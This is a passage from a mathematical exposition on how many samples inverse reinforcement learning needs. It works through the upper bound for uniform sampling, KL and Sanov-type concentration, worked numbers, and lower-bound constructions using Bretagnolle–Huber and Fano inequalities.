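2. Update the estimated transition probabilities $\hat p_h(s'|s,a)$. After $n$ rounds, the estimates for each combination $(s,a,h)$ rest on $n$ observed next states.
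3. Compute a confidence width for each combination,
$$\mathcal{C}_h(s,a)=2\sqrt2\,(H-h+1)\sqrt{\frac{\beta(n,\delta)}{n}},\qquad \beta(n,\delta)=\log\frac{SAH}{\delta}+(S-1)\log\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{n}{S-1}\Big)\Big).$$
4. Stop if the largest width is at most $\varepsilon$, and otherwise run another round. After stopping, return the exact feasible set of the estimated problem.

Logarithms are natural, and $e$ is their base. The width limits how much the estimation error at $(s,a,h)$ can add to the Hausdorff distance. (The main text of the paper has an extra factor of $\sqrt2$ in the width. The proof in its appendix does not need this factor, and the final bound leaves it out.)

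The largest width is always at the first stage, where the most reward is still to come, and it depends on the data only through $n$. The learner can therefore work out the number of rounds before it makes any queries. A stopping rule matters more for algorithms that choose where to sample based on earlier samples.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof combines three inequalities. The first concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

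$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\log\frac{\hat p(s')}{p(s')},$$

which is zero when the observed frequencies $\hat p$ equal the true probabilities $p$ and grows as they move apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the divergence at every state, action and stage is at most $\beta(n,\delta)/n$, and this holds after every round simultaneously.

The second is Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a total absolute error: $\|\hat p-p\|_1\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)}$, where $\|\hat p-p\|_1$ is the sum of $|\hat p(s')-p(s')|$ over all next states. The third, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove, bounds the Hausdorff distance by twice the largest value of $(H-h+1)\,\|\hat p_h-p_h\|_1$ when the learner knows the expert's policy.

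To see why, write $\kappa$ for that largest value. Take a feasible reward, keep its values and fines, and replace the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones. Each entry changes by $|(\hat p_h-p_h)V_{h+1}|$, which is at most $\kappa$ because no value exceeds the number of stages left. The new entries are at most $1+\kappa$ in absolute value, so dividing them all by $1+\kappa$ brings the reward back into $[-1,1]$ and moves each entry by at most another $\kappa$. The same argument works from the estimated set to the true one. Together the three inequalities give

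$$\mathcal{H}_{d^G}(\mathcal{R},\widehat{\mathcal{R}})\ \le\ 2\max_{s,a,h}(H-h+1)\,\|\hat p_h-p_h\|_1\ \le\ \max_{s,a,h}\,\mathcal{C}_h(s,a)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

when the algorithm stops.

The number of rounds follows from the width at the first stage. The condition $2\sqrt2\,H\sqrt{\beta(n,\delta)/n}\le\varepsilon$ is equivalent to

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{8H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\beta(n,\delta).$$

Each round costs $SAH$ queries, so the total is about

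$$\tau\ \approx\ \frac{8H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{SAH}{\delta}+(S-1)\log\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{n}{S-1}\Big)\Big)\right).$$

The number of rounds $n$ still appears on the right, but only inside a logarithm. Dropping the logarithmic factors other than $\log(1/\delta)$ gives the order stated at the start.

There are $SAH$ probability distributions to estimate, one for each state, action and stage. Each needs a number of samples proportional to $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, because the future rewards affected by an error in a probability can add up to $H$, and halving a sampling error takes four times as many samples. Together these give $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$, which accounts for most of the factors.

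If the transition probabilities do not change between stages, there are only $SA$ distributions. The learner pools the $H$ samples that each round provides for a state and action, so the total falls by a factor of about $H$.

Uniform sampling collects more data than necessary about late stages. At the last stage, the next state has no effect on reward, yet the algorithm samples that stage as often as the first. A learner could sample stage $h$ in proportion to $(H-h+1)^2$, which would make the widths roughly equal. Since $1^2+2^2+\dots+H^2$ is about $H^3/3$, this would cut the number of queries by roughly two thirds without changing the power of $H$.

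### Why a whole set costs more than one reward

The remaining factor, $S$, comes from requiring accuracy for every reward in the set. Consider a single state, action and stage, and fix a next-state value function $V$ before drawing any samples. Its values lie between $-H$ and $H$. The learner's error in the expected next value is $(\hat p-p)V$, which is the difference between the average of $n$ independent draws and its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

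$$|(\hat p-p)V|\ \le\ H\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of states does not appear, because the errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel.

As in the earlier example with 100 next states, the Hausdorff distance also covers rewards whose values line up with the errors. In the worst case $V$ is $H$ or $-H$ in every state, with the same sign as the error there, so

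$$\max_{|V|\le H}\,(\hat p-p)V\ =\ H\,\|\hat p-p\|_1.$$

Suppose all $S$ next states are equally likely. The typical error in each probability is about $1/\sqrt{Sn}$, so the $S$ errors add up to about $\sqrt{S/n}$. The worst-case error is therefore about $H\sqrt{S/n}$, compared with $H/\sqrt n$ for a fixed value function, and keeping it below a given level takes about $S$ times as many samples as it would for a fixed value function.

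In the example, each estimated probability is typically off by 0.002 after about 2,500 samples. The worst-case error is then 0.2, compared with 0.02 for values fixed in advance. Reducing the worst-case error to 0.02 would take about 250,000 samples.

The first sample bound for this problem has no such factor. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues studied uniform sampling in 2021 for problems with a discount factor $\gamma$, and obtained a bound of order

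$$\frac{\gamma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

Their guarantee concerns one pair of reference rewards, so it only has to control the error for particular value functions. They show that if the learner knows which actions the expert plays, then for a feasible reward with value function $V$, the estimated set contains a reward that differs from it by at most $\gamma\,|(\hat p-p)V|$ in each entry. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to $(\hat p-p)V$.

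The other factors in the 2021 bound correspond to those in the finite-horizon bound. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon, which is 100 steps when $\gamma=0.99$. Values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, and squaring this contributes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Measuring the error in optimal Q-values instead of rewards contributes another $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ if the environment where the reward will be used has the same discount factor. The bound has no extra factor for the number of stages because the transition probabilities do not change over time.

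This argument requires the reward to be fixed in advance. If an IRL algorithm selects a reward based on the samples, the corresponding value function may depend on the same errors that it multiplies, and Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed $V$ no longer applies. A bound on $\|\hat p-p\|_1$ avoids this problem because it applies to every value function, including any that depends on the samples.

### Why $S$ is added to $\log(1/\delta)$

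A bound that covers every value function must depend on $S$, but it matters whether $S$ is added to $\log(1/\delta)$ or multiplied by it. If they are multiplied, solving a problem with many states at high confidence takes a very large number of samples.

Multiplication arises naturally from treating the next states one at a time. Suppose that the learner computes a separate confidence interval for each probability $p(s')$, with a failure chance of $\delta/S$, so that all $S$ intervals hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, gives an interval with a half-width of about $\sqrt{2p(s')\log(2S/\delta)/n}$. Adding these up over next states gives

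$$\|\hat p-p\|_1\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{2S\log(2S/\delta)}{n}},$$

because the square roots of $S$ probabilities sum to at most $\sqrt S$. The required number of samples is then proportional to $S\log(1/\delta)$. This is wasteful because it allows for a data set in which all $S$ frequencies are at the edge of their intervals at once. Each of those errors is unlikely by itself, and for all of them to occur together is far less likely than $\delta$.

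A KL inequality applies to the distribution as a whole. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) derives one from Sanov's theorem, a classical result about the probability that a sample looks as if it came from a different distribution.

First, let $q$ be one set of frequencies that $n$ samples might produce. When the true distribution is $p$, the probability of seeing exactly these frequencies is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)}$. This is because each sequence of next states with frequencies $q$ is $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q,p)}$ times as likely under $p$ as under $q$, and the total probability of these sequences under $q$ is at most 1.

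Second, count the possible frequencies. There are $S$ next states, and each one appears between 0 and $n$ times. The first $S-1$ counts determine the last, so there are at most $(n+1)^{S-1}$ possibilities. The probability that the divergence exceeds a level $x$ is therefore at most

$$(n+1)^{S-1}e^{-nx}.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)\ \le\ \frac{(S-1)\log(n+1)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

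with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of states determines how many ways there are to be wrong, and $\delta$ determines how unlikely each of them must be. These quantities are multiplied in the probability, so their logarithms are added in the bound.

This inequality holds for a single $n$ fixed in advance. US-IRL uses a version that holds for all $n$ at once, which Jonsson and colleagues proved in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020). For each alternative distribution $q$, take the ratio of the data's probability under $q$ to its probability under $p$, and average this ratio uniformly over all $q$. The average starts at 1, and each new sample leaves it unchanged in expectation. A non-negative quantity with this property has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever exceeding $1/\delta$. Ménard and colleagues, who reproduce the proof in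 *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020), write the average out as an integral. After $n$ samples it is at least

$$\frac{e^{n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)}}{\binom{n+S-1}{S-1}}\ \ge\ \frac{e^{n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)}}{\big(e(1+n/(S-1))\big)^{S-1}}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the exact number of possible frequencies, so this is the counting argument again with a sharper count. If the average never exceeds $1/\delta$, then

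$$n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p,p)\ \le\ \log\frac1\delta+(S-1)\log\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{n}{S-1}\Big)\Big)\quad\text{for every } n.$$

Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/(SAH)$, so that the inequality covers every state, action and stage, gives exactly the $\beta$ in the algorithm. Kaufmann and colleagues use the same bound in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020). Reward-free exploration means collecting data about the dynamics in order to later compute a near-optimal policy for any reward. Its guarantee therefore also has to cover many value functions at once.

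Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli contrast this with a direct bound on $\|\hat p-p\|_1$ from 2003, which they say leads to the worse rate $S\log(1/\delta)$. That rate comes from a simplified form of the bound. A direct argument can also give a sum. The total absolute error is the largest value of $\sum_{s'}\sigma(s')(\hat p(s')-p(s'))$ over all $2^S$ ways of choosing each $\sigma(s')$ to be 1 or $-1$. For each choice, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above $x$ to $e^{-nx^2/2}$. Summing over the $2^S$ choices and setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives

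$$\|\hat p-p\|_1\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\,(S\log2+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}.$$

The product appears if we then replace $S\log 2+\log(1/\delta)$ with the larger but simpler $S\log(2/\delta)$. The direct argument works only for a fixed $n$, which is enough here because the learner knows $n$ in advance under uniform sampling.

### The bound in numbers

In a problem with 34 states, 5 actions and 140 stages, a learner might want an error of at most $\varepsilon=0.5$ with probability at least 99%. This target is loose, since the learner can achieve an error of 1 without any queries.

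There are $34\times5\times140=23{,}800$ distributions to estimate, and $8H^2/\varepsilon^2=627{,}200$. The stopping condition becomes

$$n\ \ge\ 627{,}200\times\Big(14.7+33\log\!\Big(e\Big(1+\frac{n}{33}\Big)\Big)\Big).$$

Substituting a guess for $n$ on the right gives a better guess on the left. Starting from 100 million, the guesses go to 339 million, 364 million and then 366 million, where they settle. US-IRL therefore queries each combination about 366 million times, for a total of $8.7\times10^{12}$ queries. At a million queries per second, this would take about 100 days.

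The published theorem replaces the implicit condition with an explicit formula:

$$\tau\le\frac{8H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{SAH}{\delta}+(S-1)C\Big),\quad C=\log\!\Big(\frac{e}{S-1}+\frac{8eH^2}{(S-1)\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{SAH}{\delta}+4e\Big)\Big).$$

Here $C$ is 14.1, and the result is $7.2\times10^{12}$. This is fewer queries than the stopping rule requires, so the printed logarithm is slightly too small. The innermost bracket, $\log(SAH/\delta)+4e$, equals 25.6, but the stopping condition requires the full value of $\beta$ there, which is 583. The discrepancy affects only the logarithmic factor, not the order of the bound.

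The following table shows how both figures change when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Published formula | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.2\times10^{12}$ | $8.7\times10^{12}$ |
| States doubled to 68 | $2.7\times10^{13}$ | $3.5\times10^{13}$ |
| Actions doubled to 10 | $1.4\times10^{13}$ | $1.7\times10^{13}$ |
| Stages doubled to 280 | $6.3\times10^{13}$ | $7.5\times10^{13}$ |
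| $\varepsilon$ halved to 0.25 | $3.1\times10^{13}$ | $3.8\times10^{13}$ |
| $\delta$ reduced to one in a million | $7.5\times10^{12}$ | $8.8\times10^{12}$ |
| Same transitions at every stage | $5.0\times10^{10}$ | $6.2\times10^{10}$ |

Doubling the number of states multiplies the published figure by 3.8, close to the factor of 4 expected from $S^2$. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 8.8, slightly more than the 8 expected from $H^3$, because the logarithm grows too. Greater confidence requires relatively few additional samples. Reducing the chance of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 9.2 to a sum of 583 in the stopping rule. The same reduction would add more than 300 if $S$ multiplied $\log(1/\delta)$.

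Much of the total comes from the proof technique. The direct argument with $2^S$ sign choices replaces the 583 with $34\log2+14.7$, or about 38, and gives the same guarantee with $5.7\times10^{11}$ queries, 15 times fewer. Hoeffding's inequality gives $2.3\times10^{11}$ queries for one feasible reward fixed in advance, so with 34 states, covering the whole set takes about two and a half times as many queries as covering one reward. This ratio rises to about 38 with 1,000 states, because $S\log2$ grows in proportion to $S$ while $\log(SAH/\delta)$ barely changes.

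## Why can no algorithm succeed with fewer samples?

For small $\varepsilon$, every $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC algorithm needs an expected number of queries of at least order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right)$$

on some problem. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli prove this in the same paper as the upper bound for uniform sampling. The two rates agree up to logarithmic factors, so this is the minimax rate. The proof assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy. A learner without that knowledge has a harder task, so the bound applies to it too.

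The proof shows that estimating the feasible set is at least as hard as telling two IRL problems apart. If two problems have feasible sets more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, then by the triangle inequality no estimate can be within $\varepsilon$ of both sets. A learner that estimates the set to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ on either problem can therefore identify the problem with at least the same probability, by choosing the one whose feasible set is closer to its estimate. When the two problems produce almost identical samples, identifying the right one this reliably takes many samples, so estimating the feasible set does too.

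The proof of the lower bound requires two families of problems. Problems with one hidden tilt give the $\log(1/\delta)$ term, and problems with hidden sign vectors give the term with the extra $S$.

### One hidden tilt

The simpler family extends the earlier two-outcome example to many states and stages. Each problem has $S-4$ decision states and two absorbing outcome states, $s_+$ and $s_-$. The remaining two states lead the agent to a decision state and do not matter to a learner that can query anywhere. In the base problem, every action in every decision state leads to $s_+$ or $s_-$ with probability $1/2$ each. The expert always plays $a_0$.

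Each alternative problem differs from the base problem in one place. At a single decision state $s$ and stage $h$, a single action $a\ne a_0$ leads to $s_+$ with probability $1/2+\varepsilon'$. In the base problem, the expert's preference for $a_0$ over $a$ requires $r(a_0)\ge r(a)$ at that state and stage. In the tilted problem it requires

$$r(a_0)-r(a)\ \ge\ \varepsilon'\sum_{l=h+1}^{H}\bigl(r_l(s_+)-r_l(s_-)\bigr).$$

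The sum has $H-h$ terms, one for each stage that the agent will spend in the outcome state. Suppose that $s_+$ has reward $-1$ and $s_-$ has reward 1 at all of those stages. The right side is then $-2\varepsilon'(H-h)$, so the reward with

$$r(a)=1,\qquad r(a_0)=1-2\varepsilon'(H-h)$$

is feasible in the tilted problem. Action $a$ pays more immediately, but it leads to the bad outcome slightly more often, and the two effects cancel. In the base problem there is no later disadvantage, so $r(a_0)$ must be at least as large as $r(a)$. The smallest repair moves both entries by $\varepsilon'(H-h)$ so that they meet halfway. The two feasible sets are therefore at least $\varepsilon'(H-h)$ apart, as long as this number is at most 1 and the reward for $a_0$ stays above $-1$. With one stage remaining and $\varepsilon'=0.1$, this is the omission error of 0.1 from the earlier example.

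A tilt just above $2\varepsilon/(H-h)$ thus puts the sets more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A smaller tilt is enough when more stages remain, because the agent collects the outcome's reward again at each one.

### Detecting the tilt

How many queries does it take to notice such a tilt? The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a lower bound. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over everything the learner might observe, and any event $B$ with complement $B^c$,

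$$P(B)+Q(B^c)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)}.$$

To prove this, we first bound the left side from below by $\sum\min(P,Q)$, where the sum runs over all possible observations. This bound holds for any event. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\bigl(\sum\sqrt{PQ}\bigr)^2\le\sum\min(P,Q)\cdot\sum\max(P,Q)$, and the last sum is at most 2. The sum $\sum\sqrt{PQ}$ is the average of $\sqrt{Q/P}$ under $P$, which by Jensen's inequality is at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)/2}$. Squaring this bound and dividing by 2 gives the result.

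Let $P$ be the distribution of the learner's observations in the base problem, $Q$ their distribution in the tilted problem, and $B$ the event that the learner guesses "tilted". A PAC learner makes each of the two possible mistakes with probability at most $\delta$, so the left side is at most $2\delta$.

The divergence on the right depends only on queries at the tilted combination $(s,a,h)$, because every other query has the same distribution of answers in both problems. If the learner makes $N$ queries there, the total divergence is the expected value of $N$ in the base problem, $\mathbb{E}_0[N]$, times the divergence of a single answer. That divergence is close to $2\varepsilon'^2$ for a small tilt, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use the looser bound of $8\varepsilon'^2$, which holds for $\varepsilon'\le1/4$. Putting this together, $2\delta\ge\frac12e^{-8\varepsilon'^2\,\mathbb{E}_0[N]}$,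 and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_0[N]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\varepsilon'^2}\log\frac{1}{4\delta}\ \approx\ \frac{(H-h)^2}{32\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{4\delta}.$$

For example, if $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\delta=0.01$, and 100 stages remain, the tilt is 0.001, and the learner has to distinguish a probability of 0.500 from one of 0.501. This takes at least 400,000 queries at that one combination.

### How the third $H$ arises

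The learner doesn't know where the tilt is, or whether there is one. The inequality above holds for every possible location of the tilt, and its expected number of queries always refers to the same base problem, in which nothing is tilted. Even there, the learner has to rule out a tilt at every combination of state, action and stage. A query at one combination reveals nothing about the others, so the queries required at each combination add up.

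Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli let the tilt hide in any of $H/2$ stages, from stage 3 to stage $H/2+2$. Each of them has at least $H/2-2$ stages after it. With $S-4$ decision states and $A-1$ actions that the expert does not play, the total is

$$\mathbb{E}_0[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{(S-4)(A-1)\,\frac H2\left(\frac H2-2\right)^2}{32\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{4\delta}.$$

The squared factor arises because even a very small tilt can matter when many stages follow it. The other factor of $H/2$ is the number of stages to check, so the product grows as $H^3$.

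Restricting the tilt to half of the stages simplifies the algebra but isn't necessary. If the tilt can be at any stage with enough stages after it, the sum of $(H-h)^2$ is about $H^3/3$ instead of $H^3/8$. The number of queries required at each stage is then proportional to $(H-h)^2$, which is close to the allocation that would waste fewer queries than uniform sampling.

When the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, a tilt appears at every stage too. Querying $a$ in $s$ at any stage then helps detect it, so the learner only has to check $SA$ combinations. This removes one factor of $H$ from the lower bound, leaving $H^2$.

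### Hidden sign vectors

With a single tilt, each combination of state, action and stage has one unknown number. To obtain another factor of $S$, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli give each combination a list of unknown numbers. They use $K$ outcome states instead of two, and $K$ decision states, so $S=2K+2$.

The expert's action $a_0$ leads to each outcome state with probability $1/K$. Every other action, at each decision state and stage, has its own hidden vector $v$ of $K$ signs, half of them $+1$ and half $-1$. The action leads to outcome state $k$ with probability

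$$\frac{1+\varepsilon' v_k}{K}.$$

The signs cancel in the sum, so the probabilities still add up to 1.

A rough count shows why this is harder to learn. In $n$ queries of one action, each outcome state comes up about $n/K$ times, with random variation of about $\sqrt{n/K}$. The sign shifts that number by $\varepsilon' n/K$, which exceeds this variation only when $n$ is at least about $K/\varepsilon'^2$. That is $K$ times as many queries as it takes to detect a single tilt of the same size.

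**How far apart the feasible sets are.** Write $L=H-h$ for the number of stages remaining, and $U_k$ for the total reward that the expert collects in outcome state $k$ during those stages, which lies between $-L$ and $L$. The expert's preference for $a_0$ over $a$ requires

$$r(a_0)-r(a)\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon'}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K v_kU_k.$$

We compare this with a problem that replaces $v$ with a vector $w$ differing from it in $D$ positions. Let outcome state $k$ have reward $-v_k$ at every remaining stage, so that $U_k=-v_kL$. The right side is then $-\varepsilon'L$ for the problem with $v$. For the problem with $w$, it is $-\varepsilon'L(1-2D/K)$, because the product $w_kv_k$ is $1$ in $K-D$ positions and $-1$ in the other $D$.

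The reward with $r(a)=1$ and $r(a_0)=1-\varepsilon'L$ is therefore feasible for $v$ but misses the condition for $w$ by $2\varepsilon'LD/K$. Let $t$ be the largest change to any entry in a repair. Changing the two action rewards closes at most $2t$ of the shortfall. Changing the outcome rewards moves each $U_k$ by at most $Lt$ and so closes at most another $\varepsilon'Lt$. This gives

$$(2+\varepsilon'L)\,t\ \ge\ \frac{2\varepsilon'LD}{K},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad t\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon'LD}{2K}$$

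when $\varepsilon'L\le2$, a condition that also keeps $r(a_0)$ above $-1$. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli reach the same expression, although the preprint's derivation swaps the rewards of the two actions partway through.

If $v$ and $w$ differ in only a few positions, their feasible sets are close, and the learner can succeed without telling them apart. The proof therefore uses a packing, a collection of vectors in which any two differ in many positions.

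The first $K/2$ signs can be anything, because the other half can always restore the balance. This gives $2^{K/2}$ patterns. We pick one, discard every pattern that differs from it in $K/16$ positions or fewer, and repeat with those that remain. Each pick removes at most $(8e)^{K/16}$ patterns, or about $2^{0.28K}$, so the process yields at least $2^{0.22K}$ vectors, more than the $2^{K/5}$ that the proof needs.

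Any two of these vectors differ in more than a sixteenth of their positions, so the feasible sets are more than $\varepsilon'L/32$ apart. With a tilt of $\varepsilon'=64\varepsilon/L$, they are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

**Identifying one vector among many.** The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality compares only two problems, so it cannot exploit a large collection. Fano's inequality can. If the data come from one of $M$ equally likely problems, any rule for guessing which one has an average error probability of at least

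$$1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}+\log2}{\log M},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence of the $M$ problems from a common reference. Identifying one of $M$ possibilities takes about $\log M$ units of information, and the divergence limits how much the samples provide. (The preprint prints the $\log 2$ with the wrong sign here but uses the right one afterwards.)

In the reference problem, the action under test leads to all outcome states with equal probability. One answer then contributes a divergence of at most $2\varepsilon'^2$. Since a PAC learner's error probability is at most $\delta$, the number of queries at this combination, averaged over the vectors in the packing, satisfies

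$$\overline{\mathbb{E}[N]}\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\delta)\log M-\log 2}{2\varepsilon'^2}\ \ge\ \frac{L^2\log2}{8192\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{(1-\delta)K}{5}-1\right).$$

The factor $K$ in the last bracket comes from $\log M$, and it is the source of the second $S$.

For each combination of decision state, unplayed action and stage, we draw a vector from the packing independently at random. The inequality holds on average at each combination, whatever the vectors at the others. At least one assignment of vectors must require at least the average total number of samples. If the vectors are placed in $H/2$ stages, there are $K(A-1)H/2$ combinations, so the total for that assignment is of order $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$.

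An algorithm must work on both families, so the larger of the two bounds applies. This is at least half their sum, which gives the combined rate. Ignoring constants, the term with $S$ dominates unless $\delta$ is smaller than $e^{-S}$, which is less than two in a quadrillion for 34 states.

### Conditions and constants

The theorem in the main text requires at least 9 states and 12 stages, and does not restrict $\varepsilon$. For the sign-vector problems, the appendix of the preprint requires at least 16 states and 131 stages, but even these conditions are too weak for the construction. It needs $K$ to be a multiple of 16, so the smallest possible $S$ is 34. If the vectors are hidden in half of the stages, the construction also needs about 260 stages to keep $\varepsilon'$ at or below $1/2$ for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1, as intended in the appendix.

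The long horizon is unnecessary because the construction only works for small $\varepsilon$. The reward $1-\varepsilon'L$ must be at least $-1$, and $\varepsilon'L$ is about $64\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $1/32$. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use the same tilt at every stage, which lowers the limit to about $1/64$. For $\varepsilon$ below that limit, a horizon of 12 stages is enough.

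No lower bound of this kind can hold for $\varepsilon\ge1/2$ if the learner may report any set. It can report all rewards with entries between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ without making any queries. Halving any feasible reward gives a member of the reported set at most $1/2$ away. The zero reward is always feasible and is within $1/2$ of every reward in the reported set. The Hausdorff distance between the reported set and the feasible set is therefore at most $1/2$.

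The printed constants need correcting too. For one hidden tilt, the appendix simplifies its last line to

$$\frac{SAH^3}{2048\,\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta.$$

With 9 states, 2 actions, 12 stages and $\delta=1/32$, the simplified bound is $53/\varepsilon^2$, but the line it comes from gives only $31/\varepsilon^2$. The simplification is valid for larger problems. In the bound from the sign vectors, the printed constant is $1/5120$, but for large problems and $\delta=1/2$ the proof supports only about $1/3{,}800{,}000$. The theorem adds the two bounds, although the argument justifies only half their sum. These discrepancies don't change the powers of $H$, $S$, $A$ or $\varepsilon$.

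The constants matter when computing an actual number of samples. In the earlier example with 34 states, 5 actions, 140 stages and $\delta=0.01$, the hidden tilt gives a lower bound of $1.6\times10^7$ queries when $\varepsilon$ is just under $0.5$. The sign-vector problems do not apply at that accuracy. Uniform sampling stops after $8.7\times10^{12}$ queries, more than 500,000 times as many.

The lower bound is easy to raise to about $1.7\times10^8$ by allowing the tilt at any stage that has enough stages after it and using the exact divergence instead of $8\varepsilon'^2$. The upper bound from the sharper analysis of uniform sampling is $5.7\times10^{11}$ queries, still more than 3,000 times as large. The bounds therefore match only in how they grow, and the number of samples needed for any particular problem size remains very uncertain.

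For small $\varepsilon$, where both families apply, the constants also keep the second factor of $S$ from affecting the lower bound in problems of moderate size. With $\delta=0.01$, the bound from sign vectors exceeds the one from a hidden tilt only above roughly 24,000 states. The threshold is this high mostly because of loose steps in the proof, such as requiring vectors to differ in only a sixteenth of their positions.

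### An earlier bound for finding one reward

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) had already used Fano's inequality to show that a learner needs on the order of $S\log S$ samples. Their learner has the easier goal of finding a single reward that makes the expert optimal. They study discounted problems with two actions and rewards that depend only on the state.

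The definition includes a margin because the zero reward would otherwise always count as a solution. A problem is $\beta$-strictly separable if there is a reward, with absolute values that sum to 1, for which the expert's action has an expected next-state value at least $\beta$ higher than the other action's in every state.

Komanduru and Honorio construct their hard problems geometrically. In each problem, the expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the problems differ in the transition probabilities of the other action. Each row of the difference between the two transition matrices defines a flat boundary through the origin. The feasible rewards lie on one side of all these boundaries, so they form a cone. To build many such cones, Komanduru and Honorio spread points over a sphere so that no two are too close, join neighbouring points into the facets of a polytope,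 and build one cone on each facet. The reward at the centre of a cone explains the expert's behaviour in that problem and in none of the others. Choosing the right reward from these central rewards therefore means identifying the problem, and the number of problems, one per facet, grows quickly with the number of states.

The result has no $\varepsilon$, because a reward from the collection is either right or wrong. It also has no factor for the number of actions, because there are always two. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, who interpret the $S\log S$ as a number of trajectories, point out that the result concerns identifying a reward within a finite collection, not the accuracy of an estimated set. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Komanduru and Honorio analysed a particular algorithm for the same kind of problem and obtained a much larger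 upper bound, which grows as $S^2\log S/(\alpha\beta^2)$ for a fixed discount factor. The quantity $\alpha$ is a minimum probability of reaching each state in one step, so it is at most $1/S$.

The margin also keeps the problem solvable. Consider a two-stage problem with rewards that depend only on the state. The expert's action leads to $s_+$ with probability $1/2+\eta$, and the alternative leads there with probability $1/2$. The expert is optimal exactly when the reward of $s_+$ is at least that of $s_-$. If the expert's probability is $1/2-\eta$ instead, the inequality reverses. The two feasible sets are distance 1 apart however small $\eta$ is, because the reward with 1 for $s_+$ and $-1$ for $s_-$ has to change by 1 in both entries to enter the other set.

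Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use this example to argue that estimating transition probabilities is not an efficient way to recover such a restricted set. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, telling the two problems apart takes at least about $\log(1/4\delta)/(8\eta^2)$ queries, which grows without limit as $\eta$ shrinks. So a stronger conclusion holds for state-only rewards and $\varepsilon<1/2$, namely that no finite number of samples is enough for every problem. When $\eta$ is very small, the expert's action cannot be better by $\beta$, so requiring that margin rules out such problems. The finite bound at the start of this section depends on allowing separate rewards for different actions, so that a small change in reward can compensate for a small change in the transition probabilities.

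### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

Similar formulas appear elsewhere in reinforcement learning, but $\varepsilon$ and "sample" often mean different things in them. In the bound for the feasible set, $\varepsilon$ limits the error in individual rewards, and a sample is one transition. In work on exploration, $\varepsilon$ usually limits the loss in value, and a sample is a whole episode of $H$ transitions.

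The table below gives lower bounds for time-inhomogeneous problems, with the last column converted to transitions. The entry for one known reward is a lower bound on the number of transitions needed to find a near-optimal policy when the learner knows the reward function from the start.

| Task | $\varepsilon$ limits | Lower bound as stated | In transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the feasible set | Reward error | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}(S+\log\frac1\delta)$ transitions | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}(S+\log\frac1\delta)$ |
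| Find a policy for one known reward | Value loss | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ episodes | $\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta$ |
| Reward-free exploration, before 2024 | Value loss | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}(\frac SH+\log\frac1\delta)$ episodes | $\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}(\frac SH+\log\frac1\delta)$ |
| Reward-free exploration, since 2024 | Value loss | $\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}(S+\log\frac1\delta)$ episodes | $\frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}(S+\log\frac1\delta)$ |

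In the lower bounds, as in the upper bounds, the second factor of $S$ appears only when the learner has to cover every reward. No algorithm can avoid this factor when estimating the feasible set or in reward-free exploration.

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli improved the lower bound for reward-free exploration, using a construction similar to the one for IRL. They raised the term with $S$ from $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors because RF-Express, an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues, achieves it.

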